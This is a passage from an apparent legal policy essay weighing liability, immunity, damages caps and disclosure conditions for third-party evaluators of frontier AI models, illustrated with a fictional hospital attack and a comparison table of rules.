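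Just culture is mainly about punishment. Italy has tried something like it for doctors. Under a 2017 law, a doctor who causes a death through lack of skill can escape criminal punishment if they followed suitable official guidelines, but the patient's family can still seek compensation. The FRONTIER Act would do nearly the reverse for AI verifiers. It would remove compensation and leave the criminal law in place.

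### The case for protecting evaluators

Few organisations can test the most advanced models, and a small group of specialists does much of the work. If one lawsuit bankrupted METR, several developers would lose an evaluator. A shortage of evaluators would also strengthen those still willing to risk being sued, perhaps large consulting firms that sell other services to the same developers.

An evaluator's fees and assets are also small compared with the damage a disaster can cause. Suppose an evaluator charges $400,000 for a test and has $20 million in assets and insurance, and a danger it missed contributes to a $2 billion disaster. Even if the victims took everything the evaluator had, they would recover only one cent for each dollar they lost. Liability above $20 million cannot compensate anyone or make the evaluator more careful, because the evaluator has nothing more to lose. Victims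 would therefore lose very little if evaluators were immune from liability above that amount, provided they could still sue the developer.

Supporters of immunity also hope it would make reports franker. An evaluator that did not fear a lawsuit could write "we think there is a 5 per cent chance that this safeguard fails" instead of "we cannot rule out failure". It could also agree to examine dangers that nobody knows how to test for, where a competent evaluator is most likely to be wrong.

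Experts may not need immunity from lawsuits to be frank. English courts long protected expert witnesses from claims by their own clients, on the theory that experts would otherwise be afraid to concede points to the other side. In *Jones v Kaney* (2011), an injured motorcyclist sued a psychologist who had signed a joint statement that badly damaged his case, and who later said it did not reflect her real view. The UK Supreme Court abolished the immunity by five votes to two. The majority noted that English barristers had lost a similar immunity a decade earlier without becoming less willing to do their duty to the court. However, AI evaluators often lack both the insurance and the settled standard of competence that barristers have.

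### The case against immunity

Immunity protects careless evaluators as well as careful ones. An evaluator that depends on developers for access has a reason to please them, and the fear of being sued by victims is one of the few pressures against doing so. Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when that pressure is weak. Before the 2008 crisis they were hard to sue, and they overrated the mortgage securities of companies that paid their fees. But making the agencies easier to sue after the crisis did not clearly improve their ratings.

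The threat of losing a licence can replace some of the pressure of lawsuits, but only if the regulator is willing to revoke licences. With five developers and perhaps three licensed verifiers, revoking one licence could leave some developers unable to comply with the law, which a regulator has to consider but a victim's lawyer does not.

Immunity also deprives victims of information. A lawsuit can force an evaluator to hand over its logs and emails, and victims may learn from them how a developer misled it. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessment reports sent to the government would be exempt from public-records requests, and a claim against the verifier would usually end before the two sides exchanged documents. Victims could still demand documents in a lawsuit against the developer, but they might never learn what the verifier privately thought.

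None of these arguments justifies strict liability, which would make evaluators pay for every danger they missed, even when they were careful. In the 2026 paper *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher argues against strict liability and in favour of more transparency. Strict liability works best when the defendant controls the danger and can include the cost of accidents in its price. A developer can do both, but an evaluator can't retrain a model, and if it had to cover all the harm from dangers it missed, it would have to charge as much as an insurer or stop working.

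Transparency also works sooner than a damages award, which comes years after the report. If an evaluator publishes its method, another evaluator can find the mistake before anyone is hurt. But transparency won't pay a victim's medical bills, so it can support negligence law but can't replace it.

### Narrower protections and the hospital attack

In the fictional hospital attack, a patient died after an evaluator gave the model only one hour at each practice network, though other evaluators normally allowed a day. In this example, the patient's family can prove a duty and causation, and its loss is $10 million.

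The table compares five rules. In the second column, the evaluator chose the one-hour limit carelessly. In the third, its staff also knew from the logs that the model was still making progress in nine tests and ignored this. In the last, they never ran the tests.

| Rule | Careless limit | Ignored logs | Invented results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
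| Liability only for gross negligence | Nothing | Probably $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million cap, except for deliberate wrongdoing | $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Immunity if the evaluator publishes its methods and limits | $10 million, because the report omitted the one-hour limit | $10 million | $10 million |
| FRONTIER Act immunity | $10 million, because one death is not a catastrophe | $10 million | $10 million |

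A gross negligence standard separates the second column from the third, roughly as just culture does. But a jury that knows about the death may find almost any mistake grossly negligent. The standard also does little to save the evaluator the cost of a trial, since whether carelessness was gross usually depends on the detailed facts.

A cap on damages tells the evaluator and its insurer the most they could have to pay. But the same cap applies whether the evaluator ran a test slightly too short or wilfully ignored a log, and it works badly in a large disaster. If 60 families had to share $2 million, each would receive about $33,000. A cap would be fairer if the law required every evaluator to carry insurance and set the cap at the insured amount, so that money would at least be available to pay claims up to the cap.

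Making immunity depend on publication would change what evaluators do before anything goes wrong. An evaluator that wanted the protection would have reported that it allowed one hour per network and that the model was still making progress in nine networks when time ran out. The developer could then have paid for longer tests. If it released the model anyway, the family would have a much stronger claim against the developer, which made the decision and has more money.

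The condition needs two additions. First, an evaluator should still be liable for gross negligence. Otherwise it could run each test for one minute, disclose this honestly and be immune. Second, filing the full report with a regulator should satisfy the condition, as long as the public version states that something important is missing. Developers can often redact reports, and could otherwise remove an evaluator's protection by deleting the description of its method.

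The best rule would protect evaluators that disclosed their methods, their limits and any access the developer refused. They would be liable to victims only for gross negligence, up to the amount of a compulsory insurance policy, and for deliberate wrongdoing, without a cap. The same protection should cover good-faith warnings that prove false. The rule should apply whether one person dies or 51, and should cover subcontractors and unlicensed evaluators as well as licensed verifiers. The developer would remain liable under ordinary law.

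Under this rule, the family in the hospital case could still hold the evaluator liable for the careless one-hour limit, because the report did not disclose it, and could recover its full loss if the insurance covered it. If the evaluator had disclosed the limit, the family would have to rely on the developer, and might recover little or nothing if the developer was bankrupt or had acted carefully. A compensation fund paid for by developers, like the one for injuries from emergency vaccines, could cover those cases without making evaluators pay for dangers that nobody knew how to find.
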